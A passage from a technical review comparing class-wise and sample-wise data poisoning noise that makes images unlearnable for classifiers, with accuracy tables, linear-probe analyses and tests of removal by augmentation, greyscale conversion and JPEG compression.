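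Fooling a trained network isn't enough to make a strong poison, however. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested attacks that recolour the whole image by a smooth rule. These fooled a trained ResNet-18 on at least 95% of the images, yet networks trained on the recoloured images still reached 80% to 87%. (Such attacks don't obey the 8/255 cap, so they had, if anything, more freedom.)

Class-wise noise is not always stronger than sample-wise noise. In the 2023 comparison, which used the same training recipe for every poison, sample-wise error-maximizing noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 7.96%, lower than any class-wise poison did. On CIFAR-100, class-wise error-minimizing noise was stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.72%, compared with 5.93% for the sample-wise noise. It was also stronger on the vision transformer, where accuracy was 12.19%, compared with 31.33% for the sample-wise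 noise.

These comparisons vary the noise's objective as well as whether it is class-wise or sample-wise. The six-way test still has the only matched pair for error-maximizing noise, and later results suggest that the sample-wise noise in that pair was badly under-optimized. A fair test would need class-wise error-maximizing noise optimized about as thoroughly as the sample-wise noise in the later results.

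Experiments by Fowl and colleagues on the full ImageNet suggest that sample-wise noise works better when it is partly coordinated within each class. When the attack could push each image towards any wrong class, a network trained on the poisoned images still reached 36.63% accuracy, compared with 66.56% for training on clean data. When the attack used a fixed target for each class, as in the hen-to-ostrich example, accuracy fell to 1.45%. They argue that without fixed targets the attack pushes images into fairly few classes, so the noise carries little information about the label and the network can ignore it. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, fixing the target made almost no difference at the full noise budget (7.25% accuracy with fixed targets and 6.25% without), but at half the budget it lowered accuracy from 40.14% to 23.79%.

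They also repeated the face recognition test with targets fixed in this way. Recognition of the protected people fell to 8%, half the rate Huang and colleagues had reported.

### Recent methods and pretrained models

Newer sample-wise methods have closed much of the gap without using a shared pattern. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, noise made separately for each image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and 2.11% on CIFAR-100, close to the best class-wise error-minimizing results of 14.49% and 1.72%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to 2.26% with a budget of 8/255. Huang and colleagues needed class-wise noise and twice that budget to reach 2.70% on a different subset. Sample-wise noise therefore seems to have been weaker in the early comparisons at least partly because of how Huang and colleagues optimized it.

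The same paper remeasured error-minimizing noise and got 24.82%, in line with the 2023 figure for the sample-wise form. *When Priors Backfire* lists error-minimizing noise at 16.42%, 13.45%, 16.93% and 14.71% on four networks trained from scratch. These figures are almost certainly copied rather than independently measured, because they match the class-wise results of Huang and colleagues on the same four networks to the second decimal.

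Most of this evidence concerns networks that start from random weights. Trainers often start from a pretrained network instead, which changes the results for both forms of noise. *When Priors Backfire* fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 84.10% after training on clean images and 61.82% after training on images with error-minimizing noise. If that noise was class-wise, as the copied row suggests, giving each class one pattern isn't enough to overcome pretraining. Generating the noise on a pretrained surrogate lowered accuracy only slightly, to 59.84%.

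The paper's own class-wise method does much better, at 14.40%. During crafting, the surrogate trains on images that carry the noise of their own class. The noise must then make the surrogate misclassify images of other classes. For example, the "ship" noise must make it classify a picture of a dog as a ship, so the noise has to override the features the surrogate has learned for dogs. The method first crafts separate noise for each image, then averages it over each class. The paper reports results only for the averaged noise. Without a matched test on the noise before averaging, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from sharing noise within a class and how much from the new objective.

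Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested sample-wise noise against a trainer who keeps some pretrained layers frozen. With error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 18.47% accuracy. Accuracy was 64.93% with the first two pretrained blocks frozen and 43.15% with the last two frozen. Their explanation is that the early layers of a pretrained network respond mostly to the coarse structure of natural images and damp finer noise before it reaches the layers that are still learning. Fine-grained class-wise noise might be damped too, while a class-wise pattern of large colour blocks might get through, but they don't compare class-wise and sample-wise noise.

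The only matched pair for transformers is from 2023 and used a network trained from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* tested three pretrained transformers and found them harder to poison than the older networks. One earlier poison left them with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's own class-wise method worked better on them than the alternatives, but it again had no sample-wise counterpart. The 2023 measurements appear to be the latest in which both forms come from the same objective and go through the same training, so it is still an open question which form is stronger for pretrained models.

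## Measurements during training

Most of the accuracies compared so far were measured at the end of training, but a trainer doesn't have to use the final version of a network. Trainers commonly save a copy after every epoch, test each copy on held-out images (the validation set) and keep the best one. This practice, called early stopping, is a routine defense against overfitting, whether or not the trainer suspects poisoning. If a network classifies clean images well at epoch 8 and badly at epoch 100, the trainer can use the copy from epoch 8, and the poison fails to protect the data.

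For this reason, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued in 2022 for judging poisons by peak accuracy, the highest clean test accuracy a network reaches at any point in training. This measure suits a trainer who has clean validation images. Final accuracy is a better guide for a trainer without them, because a validation set taken from the scraped data also carries the noise, and a network that classifies by the noise will score well on it. Early stopping on such images would probably select a late checkpoint that performs poorly on clean images.

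A model trained on poisoned data often performs best on clean images early in training. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the poisoned training images and the clean test images. Then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell sharply. They call the first few epochs a "golden window" for learning the real content of the images. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) saw something similar in much smaller models trained on class-wise one-pixel noise, including a one-layer classifier with 12 inputs. The weights moved towards the best solution, then drifted away from it.

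The length of the window depends on the noise. In the six-way test by Huang and colleagues, stopping training at about epoch 15 was enough to avoid the effect of class-wise random noise. Class-wise error-maximizing noise was harder to avoid, since accuracy never rose above 50%. Error-minimizing noise, both class-wise and sample-wise, stayed effective throughout training.

### How fast networks learn 25 poisons

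Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured this more systematically. They made 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, 15 with class-wise noise and 10 with sample-wise noise, and trained a ResNet-18 on each for 100 epochs. They measured speed by the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.61.

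Poisons that networks learned faster had lower peak accuracy. This is partly expected, since a network can reduce its training loss by learning either the noise or the content. If the noise is hard to learn, the network has to rely more on content early in training, and clean test accuracy rises in the meantime. Measuring in whole epochs is also too coarse to distinguish poisons of similar speed, since nearly 85% of them crossed the threshold by epoch 10.

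These are the results for five of the poisons:

| Noise | Form | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, pixel by pixel | Class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Random, four regions | Class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-maximizing, 250 steps | Sample-wise | 57.30% | 8.15% |

Class-wise error-minimizing noise lowers test accuracy at the end of training by 13.6 points more than sample-wise noise does. Peak accuracy during training differs by half a point, which is about the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 images. A trainer who used clean validation images to stop near the peak would therefore lose about as much accuracy to either form. This comparison covers one pair of poisons on one dataset and one network, and the other matched comparisons report only final accuracy.

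Error-maximizing noise looks much weaker by this standard. Its final accuracy is the lowest in the table, but a trainer who stopped at epoch 8 would have a network seven times as accurate as the final one. More optimization steps don't reliably prevent this early peak. The version with 100 steps peaked lower, at 45.02%, but it also came from a different surrogate.

Class-wise random noise does worst of the five at the peak, even though every image in a class carries the same pattern. A linear classifier can easily separate these patterns, but a deep network evidently doesn't always learn them first.

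### Region noise and the size of the patches

Region noise helps show what makes a class-wise pattern quick to learn, because changing the number of regions makes the pattern coarser or finer while the noise stays random, class-wise and at the full budget. Besides the four-region patterns described earlier, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made versions with fewer or more regions, again with one random sign per region and colour channel. The patches are 16 pixels square with four regions and 8 pixels square with sixteen. With 1,024 regions, every pixel is its own region, which gives the pixel-by-pixel random noise in the table.

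Peak accuracy was 75.83% with one region, where each image gets a faint tint, and 34.96% with two. It was lowest with four and sixteen regions, at 24.51% and 24.54%. It rose again with finer patterns, to 33.21% for 64 regions, 44.26% for 128 and 66.58% for 1,024. This rise is barely visible in final accuracy, which was between 11% and 21% for every pattern with four or more regions.

Large patches probably help because the early layers of a convolutional network combine small neighbourhoods of pixels. Averaging a 3 × 3 neighbourhood inside a flat patch leaves the noise at its full 8/255, whereas averaging nine independent random signs reduces it to about a third of that. Later layers combine larger areas, so fine-grained noise fades further unless the network learns filters that match its exact arrangement. Random crops make such filters harder to learn by shifting the pattern from one epoch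 to the next. Until the network learns them, it can reduce its loss by learning what ships and birds look like.

Patches can also make sample-wise noise quick to learn. The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues differs from image to image, though the patterns within a class scatter around a common centre. It worked only in patches, and with them clean test accuracy stayed low throughout training. Patch size can therefore matter more than whether every image in a class has exactly the same pattern.

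However, coarse structure alone is not enough. The smooth, low-frequency class-wise patterns in the 2022 study had peaks between 43% and 76%. This may be because a smooth wave reaches the full noise budget only at its crests and troughs, while a flat patch uses it at every pixel. Region noise also has the practical drawback of being faintly visible.

Optimization seems to be another way to get noise that networks learn quickly. The procedure for error-minimizing noise keeps the surrogate barely trained between adjustments, so it presumably favours patterns that a new network learns early. This would explain why random class-wise noise can match or beat optimized noise at the end of training and still have a peak twice as high. For class-wise noise on ResNet-18, the main benefit of optimization may be a shorter window.

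### Why training reaches the shortcut first

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how far a network's weights move when it fits a poisoned dataset. Their class-wise noise sets one pixel to a fixed colour, at a position chosen for each class. Networks reached very high training accuracy on the poisoned data within several epochs, much faster than on clean data. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights were also much closer to their random starting values than they were with clean data.

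A network that recognizes the real content would fit the poisoned images too. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data correctly classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images and 94.00% of the images with error-minimizing noise. Wu and colleagues conclude that this better solution still exists but that training converges to a closer one.

If that is right, a different starting point should change the outcome. *When Priors Backfire* reports such a change for networks pretrained on ImageNet. When these networks trained on images with error-minimizing noise, their weights changed about as much as on clean data, and training and test accuracy rose together. Replacing more and more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones steadily lowered test accuracy. The measurements on networks trained from scratch may therefore poorly predict what happens during fine-tuning.

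A good starting point doesn't always help, though. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on clean CIFAR-10, using images with one pixel changed in each, and it still ended up at the bad solution.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can classify clean images poorly even if most of its layers have learned useful features. Its last layer is a linear classifier, and the layers before it turn the image into a list of features (512 numbers for ResNet-18). If the last layer relies on features of the noise, it may make little use of other features that describe the image's content.

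Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested for this in 2023. They trained networks on poisoned data for 60 epochs and saved a copy after each one. For every copy, they froze all the layers except the last, trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, and measured clean test accuracy. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result among the copies. The first row is a baseline with untrained frozen layers. Its accuracy is well above chance because even random features carry some information about an image.

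| Noise in the training data | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Class-wise random | 66.79% | 72.08% | 62.19% | 55.58% |
| Class-wise random, four regions | 48.09% | 43.29% | 48.65% | 52.60% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
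| Sample-wise error-maximizing | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |

Class-wise error-minimizing noise did the most damage to the features in all four networks. In the three convolutional networks, even the best copy was less useful than an untrained network, so the damage must have begun in the first epoch. On ResNet-18, however, the test loss with the new last layer was 2.04, compared with 2.38 for the untrained network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned some useful features. But the untrained network is a weak baseline, since giving every class the same probability would produce a loss of 2.30.

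The advantage of class-wise over sample-wise error-minimizing noise is more consistent in accuracy after retraining than in peak accuracy. After retraining, accuracy was about five to seven points lower with class-wise noise on all four networks. With ResNet-18, it was also lower on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, though by only 0.6 points on the ImageNet subset.

With class-wise random noise, the useful features appeared in the first epochs and later training overwrote them, which fits the early peak in accuracy. On SVHN, however, retraining after class-wise random noise gave 27.35% accuracy, less than the 32.05% for an untrained network, so the early period of useful learning doesn't seem to occur on every dataset.

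With error-maximizing noise, by contrast, the features kept improving throughout training, even as the network's own accuracy on clean images fell below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that this noise consists of features networks use to tell classes apart, so a new last layer can use them. Ye and colleagues measured how much the training loss could change when they slightly altered one layer's weights. For most poisons the change was small and shrank as training went on, but error-maximizing noise was an exception. They argue that researchers should study the training process instead of relying on test accuracy.

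Peak accuracy alone isn't enough to evaluate a poison. Four-region noise had the lowest peak of all 25 poisons, yet on ResNet-18 it left the network with better features than either form of error-minimizing noise did.

Retraining the last layer is more useful as a diagnostic than as a way to defeat the poison. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and it reached 82.6% accuracy. A trainer with 5,000 clean images would therefore do better to discard the poisoned data than to retrain the last layer of a network trained on it.

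### Adding the patterns to clean images

Another test is to add class-wise patterns to clean test images of other classes and see whether the trained network predicts the pattern's class. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, error-maximizing patterns worked as triggers even when only a fifth of the training images had carried them, while random and error-minimizing patterns worked only when at least four fifths had.

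The share of poisoned images probably matters because the network can't use the pattern to classify clean ships. It has to learn what ships look like, which also lets it classify most of the poisoned ships, so it needs the pattern less. Error-maximizing noise makes the content misleading, which leaves more error for the pattern to correct. Huang and colleagues similarly explain that such images are hard examples and the network focuses more on them.

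A network can learn both the content and the pattern. With class-wise error-minimizing noise on 80% of the images, clean test accuracy was 87.23%, but the patterns apparently changed the prediction about three quarters of the time. A trainer who tested this network only on clean images would see little wrong. When every image is poisoned, the network never has to classify a clean image during training, and a pattern can override the content almost completely, as *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* showed in tests with mismatched noise.

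Sample-wise noise has no single pattern per class to use as a trigger, but the noise from one training image can be moved to another. Wu and colleagues shuffled the noise among the training images and counted how often the network predicted the class the noise came from. With error-minimizing noise, probably the sample-wise form, it did so 48.97% of the time, compared with about 10%, the chance rate, for a network trained on clean data.

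With the class-wise one-pixel noise, the rate was 72.43%, but this probably understates how much the network relied on the pixel. The noise for each image is the difference between the target colour and the pixel's original colour, so adding it to another image usually gives the pixel the wrong colour. The error-minimizing noise doesn't have this problem. About half of its patterns still worked on images they were not made for, so patterns made for the same class probably have something in common.

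## Linear probes: does sample-wise noise carry a class pattern?

Researchers disagree about whether sample-wise noise has any link to the label. Class-wise noise predicts the label by design, but Huang and colleagues saw "no explicit correlation between the noise and the label" in sample-wise noise. They thought it worked one image at a time, by lowering each image's error.

Yu and colleagues separated the noise from the images and found that a linear model could predict the label from the noise alone almost without error.

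### Fitting a linear model to the noise

Yu and colleagues used a test called a linear probe. They turned the noise on each CIFAR-10 training image into a vector of 3,072 numbers, scaled the vector to length 1 and gave it the image's label. They then trained a linear classifier on these vectors and measured its accuracy on the same vectors. They also trained a small neural network with 30 hidden units.

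| Input | Linear model | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximizing noise, fixed target class | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximizing noise, no target class | 91.5% | 99.9% |

Two other poisons, made by quite different methods, also scored 100%. The surrogates all used ReLU, an activation function that makes a network piecewise linear, so Yu and colleagues checked whether this explained the result. They crafted new noise using surrogates with a smooth activation function, and the scores were almost the same.

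These are training accuracies, so some of the success could be memorization. Even if the noise were independent of the labels, a least-squares classifier with 3,072 weights per class would fit part of the data, because each of the 50,000 images pulls the weights slightly towards its own label. By a rough calculation, this raises the score of the right class by about 3,072/50,000 ≈ 0.06, while the ten scores vary at random by about 0.07. The right class would then score highest about 30% of the time, so memorization alone can't explain accuracies of 91.5% and 100%.

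A perfect probe score shows that sample-wise noise is linked to the label, but not that the patterns within a class are the same or even similar. A linear classifier can memorize about 3,000 arbitrary patterns, so it could also sort a dataset with 300 unrelated patterns for each of ten classes.

The test also needs the noise on its own. A trainer without the original photographs doesn't have this and can only probe whole poisoned images, as Zhu and colleagues did.

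### Why separate calculations give related noise

The poisoner optimizes each image's noise separately, so it may seem odd that the results have anything in common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, explain it for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and random weights, and it sorts images into two classes by the sign of its output

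f(x) = Σ_j a_j · max(0, ⟨w_j, x⟩)

where w_j holds the weights of hidden unit j and a_j is that unit's weight in the output. A unit is active if ⟨w_j, x⟩ is positive. To change the output, the poisoner moves the image along the gradient, which is the sum of a_j w_j over the active units. A different image activates different units, so its gradient is different too. But each image activates about half of them, so each gradient contains about half the terms of one fixed sum,

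v = Σ_j a_j w_j, taken over all the units.

Every gradient therefore makes an angle of about 45 degrees with v. The noise points along the gradient for one class and against it for the other, so the sign of the noise's inner product with v gives the label.

Zhang and colleagues first work this out under the simplifying assumption that each unit is active or inactive by coin toss. With m hidden units and d pixel values, the inner product of v and a gradient averages 1/2, with variance

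5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md).

For a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so a gradient on the wrong side of zero would be more than twelve standard deviations from the average. They then prove the result without the coin-toss assumption and extend it to very wide networks whose weights have barely changed during training. The proofs cover only noise from a single gradient step, without the sign function that poisoners usually apply.

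They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a very low learning rate, which keeps the weights near their starting values, and used it to craft error-maximizing noise every ten epochs. A linear model fitted the noise perfectly each time. It also did well on noise made for test images, which memorization can't explain. With a normal learning rate, the fit was imperfect but still better than the fit to clean images. Using 5, 10 or 100 optimization steps made little difference.

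This may explain the one imperfect score in the table. Error-minimizing noise comes from a surrogate with little training, which is close to the case in the proof. Error-maximizing noise comes from a fully trained surrogate, and only the version with a fixed target for each class reached 100%.

### Noise scattered around a class centre

Yu and colleagues designed their synthetic noise to test whether a link to the label is enough to make a poison work. They made it for CIFAR-10 as follows.

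1. Give each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube. A corner is a list of 25 numbers, each with one of two possible values.
2. For each image, draw 25 random numbers from a bell curve, mix them with a random matrix that belongs to the class, and add them to the corner. The results for a class form a cloud around its corner.
3. Turn each of the 25 numbers into a flat patch 8 pixels square, arrange the patches in a five-by-five grid, and crop the grid to 32 pixels square.
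4. Scale the pattern so that a typical pixel value changes by 6/255, and add it to the image.

ResNet-18 reached only 13.5% accuracy with this noise, and other networks ranged from 10.6% for DenseNet-121 to 28.3% for VGG-11. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* later reported 23.92% for ResNet-18, and the 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported 25.75%. The noise is a strong poison even at these higher figures. The poisoner never looks at the photographs, so the noise can't work the way Huang and colleagues had suggested, by lowering each image's error individually.

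This noise is sample-wise by the usual definition, because every image has its own pattern. Yet *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes it as nearly identical to a class-wise noise made of 16 random regions. The 2023 study lists it with the sample-wise poisons in its tables, but uses it to illustrate a method for removing class-wise noise. That method relies on a linear classifier trained on the poisoned images, so it depends on the patterns in each class having a common centre.

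### Swapping noise within a class

If sample-wise noise were only a class pattern with variations, it shouldn't matter which image in the class gets which variation. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* by shuffling the noise among the training images of each class before training a network on them. The table gives clean test accuracy.

| Dataset | Noise | On its own image | On another image of the class |
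|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Error-minimizing | 15.88% | 30.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 14.07% | 13.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Error-minimizing | 6.59% | 21.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 2.13% | 2.44% |

Swapping made no real difference to the synthetic noise, as expected, because that noise is generated without using the images. Error-minimizing noise became weaker but still worked. On CIFAR-10, where a network trained on clean data reached 93.8% accuracy, the swapped noise lowered accuracy by about 63 points, compared with 78 for the original noise.

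Huang and colleagues therefore seem to have been partly right. Some of the effect of error-minimizing noise depends on the match between the noise and its image, but most of it remains without that match and presumably comes from what the patterns in a class have in common.

### From one pattern per class to thousands

Class-wise and sample-wise noise are better thought of as the ends of a range, and Ren and colleagues provide a way to measure positions along it. For two classes i and j, they compute

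(σ_i + σ_j) / d_ij

where σ_i is the average distance of the patterns in class i from their centre, and d_ij is the distance between the two centres. They average this over all pairs of classes and minimize it when they craft their own noise. For class-wise noise the ratio is zero, because every pattern lies exactly at its class centre.

If a poisoner makes m independent random-sign patterns for each class and divides them evenly among the class's images, the ratio grows with m and is about √(2(m − 1)). With two patterns per class, it is about 1.4. With 5,000, one for every image in a CIFAR-10 class, it reaches 100, and the distances between the centres are what chance would produce.

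Huang and colleagues tried mixing two patterns per class, which is still close to class-wise noise. They wanted to imitate users who make their own noise or an owner who replaces a leaked pattern. The second pattern raised accuracy by about nine points, so the poison was weaker but still worked. In another test they added random noise to a single pattern per class, and accuracy was 14.94%, slightly lower than with the pattern alone. They don't specify whether each image got its own random noise. If it did, the result resembles a cloud around a class centre, and the variation didn't weaken the poison.

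Some recent noise described as sample-wise is probably much closer to class-wise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, for example, generates its noise with a linear surrogate. The gradient of a linear classifier's loss with respect to an image is a mixture of the same ten lists of weights, one per class, and only the proportions can differ between images. In addition, nine tenths of the weight in the objective goes to a term that doesn't involve the image. The patterns within a class are therefore likely to be very similar, although the paper doesn't measure this. If so, its strong results don't show that poisoning can work without a shared pattern.

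### Autoregressive noise

Autoregressive noise is the clearest case of an effective poison with no shared pattern. Each pixel value in the noise is a combination of its neighbours set by a rule for the class, and each image gets its own random starting values.

For example, in a version with a single row of pixels, each new value for ships could be the average of the previous two. For birds, it could be 1.5 times the previous value minus half the one before that.

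| Noise | Random start | Values that follow |
|---|---|---|
| First ship | 4, 0 | 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Second ship | −4, 0 | −2, −1, −1.5, −1.25 |
| Bird | 4, 0 | −2, −3, −3.5, −3.75 |

The two ship patterns are exact opposites, so their average is zero. The second ship's pattern is also closer to the bird's than to the first ship's, so sorting by the nearest pattern would fail. The rule is still easy to check. Take any three consecutive values a, b and c, and compute

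½a + ½b − c.

For both ships the result is always zero. For the bird it is 1 on the first three values and 0.5 on the next three. A short filter that slides along the row can therefore recognize a ship whatever the starting values were.

The real noise uses a 3×3-pixel window, in which the eight earlier values determine the ninth. Each class has three rules, one for each colour. For a CIFAR-10 image, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill the first two rows and columns of a 36×36 square with random numbers and compute the rest. They then cut off the first four rows and columns, so that only computed values remain, and scale the noise to a Euclidean length of 1. Noise that reached the usual cap of 8/255 at every pixel value would have a length of about 1.74, so autoregressive noise is smaller overall, although some of its individual values can exceed the cap.

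They choose the coefficients by random search, rejecting any that make the values grow without limit or that are similar to those already chosen. The coefficients in each rule add up to one, so the matching filter also gives zero on a flat area of a photograph, such as clear sky. There, the filters respond only to the noise.

Convolutional networks consist largely of small sliding filters, so they are well suited to finding such rules. To demonstrate this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand, with one filter for each of ten rules. The network records each filter's strongest positive response anywhere in the noise and predicts the class whose filter has the weakest one. It classified 50,000 noise patterns perfectly without any training.

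A linear classifier does badly on the same kind of noise. In the 2023 study it reached 39.58%, compared with 53.88% on clean photographs and almost 100% on the noise of every other poison tested. It can't do much better because the random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, which makes each pattern as likely as its opposite. A linear classifier without constants gives the two patterns opposite scores, so if the right class scores highest for one, it scores lowest for the other. The classifier can therefore be right on at most half of all new patterns. The class centres are also no further apart than chance would make them, so Ren and colleagues' ratio is about 100, the same as for independent random noise.

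Yet autoregressive noise is an effective poison. ResNet-18 trained on it had a test accuracy of 13.77% in the 2023 study and 11.75% in the original paper. Scaling the noise down to fit the usual cap weakened the poison somewhat, raising accuracy to 20.49%. The network also seems to have learned the rule. When tested as in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, which adds training noise to clean test images, it predicted the class of the noise 99.52% of the time.

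### A rule that the network finds simple

In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that effective poisons may be better described as simple noise than as linearly separable noise. More precisely, the noise in each class probably has to follow a rule that is simple for the network being trained. That rule can be a picture shared across the class, but a relation between neighbouring pixels can work as well or better.

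The comparison of networks in the autoregressive paper supports this. It includes class-wise random noise, scaled to the same total length of 1. These are the clean test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Class-wise random noise | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.45% | 11.75% |
| VGG-19 | 81.98% | 12.35% |
| GoogLeNet | 12.53% | 9.24% |
| MobileNet | 46.61% | 15.17% |
| EfficientNet | 86.89% | 13.47% |
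| DenseNet | 9.96% | 14.90% |
| Vision transformer | 74.47% | 19.66% |

A linear model can separate the class-wise patterns perfectly, but three of the seven networks still learned mostly from the photographs. Autoregressive noise worked on all seven. When the norm of the noise was halved, ResNet-18 reached 93.76% accuracy with class-wise random noise and 14.28% with autoregressive noise. Making autoregressive noise fainter doesn't change the relation between its pixels, so the matching filter still gives zero.

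Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised that the noise also worked on a vision transformer, since they had designed it for convolutions. It may have worked because this transformer first applies linear filters to squares 4 pixels wide, which are large enough to contain the 3-pixel window.

A linear probe can also find a pattern in the noise that the network hardly learns to use. Robust error-minimizing noise is almost perfectly linearly separable, but the predictions of the network trained on it rarely followed the noise when it was added to other images.

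*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes instead that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. It measures this indirectly by the accuracy a network loses when an attacker slightly alters the test images, since networks that are closer to linear should be easier to fool. With half the training data poisoned, an attack of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 13.37 points more for error-minimizing noise, and 25.15 points more for autoregressive noise, than it did after training on clean data alone. If this vulnerability came from learning a linear rule in the noise, autoregressive noise should have made networks less vulnerable than error-minimizing noise did. Networks can also become easier to fool for other reasons, so the measure doesn't settle whether they had become more linear.

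## Removal experiments

Class-wise noise is usually described as easy to remove, and sample-wise noise as easy to weaken by processing the images. Both claims have some support because they apply to different treatments. Some treatments alter images in the same general way whatever the noise looks like, and class-wise error-minimizing noise withstands these at least as well as sample-wise noise does. Others look for a pattern that the images of a class share, and these undo class-wise noise much more reliably. The measure is still clean test accuracy, but here higher accuracy means that the treatment undid more of the poison.

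### Data augmentation

Most of the experiments so far already included small random shifts and flips. Huang and colleagues tested error-minimizing noise against four stronger kinds of augmentation:

- Cutout blanks out a square, here 16 pixels wide, at a random place in the image.
- Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix replaces a region of one image with the same region of another and mixes the labels to match.
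- Fast AutoAugment applies a fixed set of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation, along with Cutout.

These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training on clean images gives 94.95%:

| Augmentation | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts and flips only | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Cutout | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70% | 22.89% |
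| Mixup | 58.51% | 17.63% |

Class-wise noise was the more resistant form every time, and the gap under Mixup was about 41 points. A likely reason is that Mixup leaves the link between a shared pattern and the label intact. If a blend is 70% ship and 30% dog, its noise is

0.7 δ_ship + 0.3 δ_dog

and its label is also 70% ship and 30% dog. The network can still read the label from the noise. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, part of the effect depends on each pattern staying with its own image, as Ren and colleagues found when they swapped patterns within a class. Mixup makes each pattern fainter and adds a second picture.

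If this is right, Mixup should help less against sample-wise noise that doesn't depend on its image, and that seems to be the case. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Mixup raised accuracy to 48.26% with error-minimizing noise, but only to 26.41% with the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues and 15.87% with autoregressive noise. The weakness therefore seems to be a property of error-minimizing noise more than of sample-wise noise in general. Its size is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues got 38.18% with Mixup on error-minimizing noise, about 20 points less than the original result.

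Class-wise noise is less resistant to removal when the patterns vary. Huang and colleagues applied Fast AutoAugment to their mixture of two patterns per class, and accuracy rose from 25.41% to 56.20%. That is higher than the 42.70% for fully sample-wise noise, so adding a second pattern per class eliminated the advantage over sample-wise noise. When they instead added random noise to a single pattern per class, Fast AutoAugment raised accuracy only to 30.40%.

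### Greyscale images and JPEG compression

Two simple treatments, greyscale conversion and JPEG compression, work better against the noise than most augmentation. Greyscale conversion keeps only a weighted average of an image's three colour channels, so noise that relies on differences between the channels mostly disappears. JPEG compression rounds off the fine variation within each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and discards more of it at lower quality settings.

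*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports both treatments for several kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. Each kind gives every image its own pattern, but the synthetic patterns scatter around a class centre, and those made with a linear surrogate probably do too.

| Noise | Shifts and flips only | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45% | 88.84% | 90.99% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
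| Error-minimizing | 24.82% | 89.15% | 25.75% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| Error-maximizing | 19.11% | 19.38% | 20.10% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 53.53% | 86.53% | 83.35% |
| Synthetic | 23.92% | 82.79% | 26.17% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Linear surrogate | 12.87% | 17.01% | 35.26% | 50.87% | 76.71% |

Converting images to greyscale undid the error-minimizing noise but had no effect on the error-maximizing noise. JPEG compression at quality 50 gave a different order, with autoregressive noise almost gone and synthetic noise still effective. A trainer who doesn't know which poison was used could try both methods. At quality 10, none of these poisons kept accuracy more than about seven points below the accuracy from training on clean images compressed the same way.

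The paper suggests that synthetic noise and its own noise resist JPEG because they rely on linear separability. That explanation is doubtful, since error-maximizing noise with fixed target classes is also linearly separable, but JPEG removed most of its effect. The large flat patches in synthetic noise are a simpler explanation, as JPEG preserves coarse structure best. These patches also make it hard to attribute the resistance to the common class centre. Testing the effect of sharing within a class would require class-wise and sample-wise noise with equally coarse patterns.

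### Adversarial training

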